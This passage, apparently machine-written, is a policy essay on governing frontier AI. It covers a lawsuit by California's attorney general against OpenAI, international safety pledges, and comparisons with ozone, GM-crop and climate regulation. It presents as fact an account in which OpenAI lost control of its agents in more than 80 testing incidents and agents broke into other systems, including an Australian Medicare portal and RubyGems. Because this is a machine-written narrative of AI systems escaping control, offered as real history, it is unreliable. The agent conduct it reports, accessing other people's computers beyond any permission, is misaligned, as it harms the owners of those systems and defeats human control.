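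On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and OpenAI a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

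Bonta's suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 is a poor fit for the break-in because it generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. The older laws also let Bonta base his case on harm that has already occurred, so a judge doesn't have to accept a forecast of catastrophe.

Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, which would total only $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once. But the court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised months before the first break-ins. OpenAI's internal documents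 may matter more than the money, because a trial could reveal who wrote those warnings and how managers answered, just as the car dealers' lawsuits exposed the Global Climate Coalition's primer.

#### Whether any sceptic moved

Altman is the best-known person who publicly changed position. After the break-in, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He had already acknowledged the hazard in 2023, when he signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so he changed his mind only about the speed of development.

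None of the prominent doubters seems to have raised his estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe. LeCun and Bessent treated the break-in as a failure of engineering or management. Narayanan became more open to one restriction, but he attributed this to the prospect of recursive self-improvement.

Several of them changed what they were willing to do. Trump and Huang signed an accord specifically on models that hack into other systems. The break-in therefore looks like a trigger event for rules on hacking, though it did much less to advance rules meant to prevent extinction. Its critics could support rules on hacking while still regarding the break-in as an engineering failure.

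Other causes were at work that summer. The first reason Amodei gave for wanting to slow down was that AI progress had suddenly accelerated. The employees' letter appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so its organisers had probably started work before the disclosure. Drafts of the letter, or dated records of what Altman and Amodei were proposing in June, would help separate the effect of the break-in from that of faster progress.

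### What countries have promised one another

Three international efforts in November 2026 produced promises or appeals, none legally binding. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

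OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were not opposed to voluntary promises in general. They may have disliked the Paris Call's text, or not wanted to join an initiative their own government was avoiding.

The United States and China have agreed to more with each other than either has accepted from a larger group. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Amodei, who opposes Chinese access to advanced chips, applauded the move. After the November meeting in Shenzhen that led to Trump's remark about "joint guardrails", Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military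 SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A government can more easily deny or reinterpret an oral commitment than a signed one.

An incident channel suits two governments that disagree about the risk, because each gets information and neither has to restrict its developers. Its value depends on whether the governments themselves hear about incidents. OpenAI agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but Australia did not learn of it until September.

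On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, though he has no power to bind them (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels was also hoping for a global agreement after the American midterm elections. Any binding treaty would need the consent of the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models, and one of those governments publicly treats the worst risk as imaginary.

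### How AI compares with the older cases

| | Ozone | GM crops | Climate | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | A few chemical companies | Very many farmers | Most of the economy | A few leading developers and a larger group behind them |
| How outsiders find a breach | Measure the gas in the air | Test the plant | Calculate emissions from fuel use | Incidents, whistleblowers, inspections |
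| Safer substitute | Yes, at a higher price | Conventional seed, often less profitable | Yes for electricity, less so elsewhere | None that developers agree on |
| Control of key inputs | Spread across producing countries | Hard, because farmers can save seed | Spread across many countries | Concentrated in a few countries' chip industries |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The industry is about as concentrated as the CFC industry was when DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. But as training gets cheaper, more companies can build a model of any given strength, so a rule aimed only at the leaders would gradually cover less of the danger.

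Breaches of AI rules are much harder to detect. Monitoring stations can't measure a training run, though very large runs use a lot of electricity. The 2026 incidents came to light mostly because agents accessed other people's computers, and researchers still took about four months to expose the RubyGems attack. If a developer trained a dangerous model and kept it contained, outsiders would have almost no evidence of it. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may raise the chance of detection more than another inspector would.

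Some researchers are looking for a safer substitute. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero wants to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, and LeCun says his approach would make systems easier to control. Neither approach has proved able to replace today's agents at work. An AI company can't change its position as DuPont did until it has a substitute to sell.

The cost of compliance depends mainly on whether a rule causes delay. Large developers already write most of the documents that SB 53 requires, but Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could cost them far more. If the next model would earn a company an extra $1 billion a month (an invented figure), the wait would cost it $2 billion to $3 billion. The company would lose less if its rivals had to wait too, so even a sceptical company has a reason to want the rule to cover everyone.

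AI is easier to control than the older cases in only one respect, which is its dependence on chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that developers use for training. TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Together, the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments could deny a developer the chips needed to train a frontier model, as the tanker sanctions denied shipowners insurance. Washington has the most influence over this supply and is therefore best placed to enforce a treaty, but it is also one of the governments most doubtful about the treaty's purpose.

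#### Disputes over the comparisons

Advocates of regulation often borrow from climate policy. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for a body like the IPCC to give governments an independent view of AI. Such a body could help governments work from shared evidence, but the IPCC takes years over each assessment, and AI models change within months. In 2024 researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment recommended dividing the work between a broad UN process and a separate expert report on advanced AI.

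Casper and colleagues used remarks about tobacco and global warming to argue that industries demand proof to delay rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the climate record contained measurements and tested models by the 1980s, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement. The Exxon case is consistent with their distinction, since researchers could compare its scientists' forecasts with later temperatures. But the distinction doesn't help a government that has to decide before any such comparison is possible.

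The ozone comparison has a similar weakness. Sunstein calculated that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone, but a government that sets the chance of AI catastrophe near zero will see no such gain. People can still borrow the Montreal Protocol's methods without assuming the hazards are alike. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that countries certify one another's AI regulation and refuse imports whose production used AI from uncertified places. They modelled this on aviation, shipping and money-laundering rules, but it works much like the protocol's limits on trade with outsiders. The AI rule would be harder to apply. Commerce Department officials in 1987 thought it nearly impossible to find CFC components inside finished goods, and a car designed with a banned AI model need not contain any trace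 of it.
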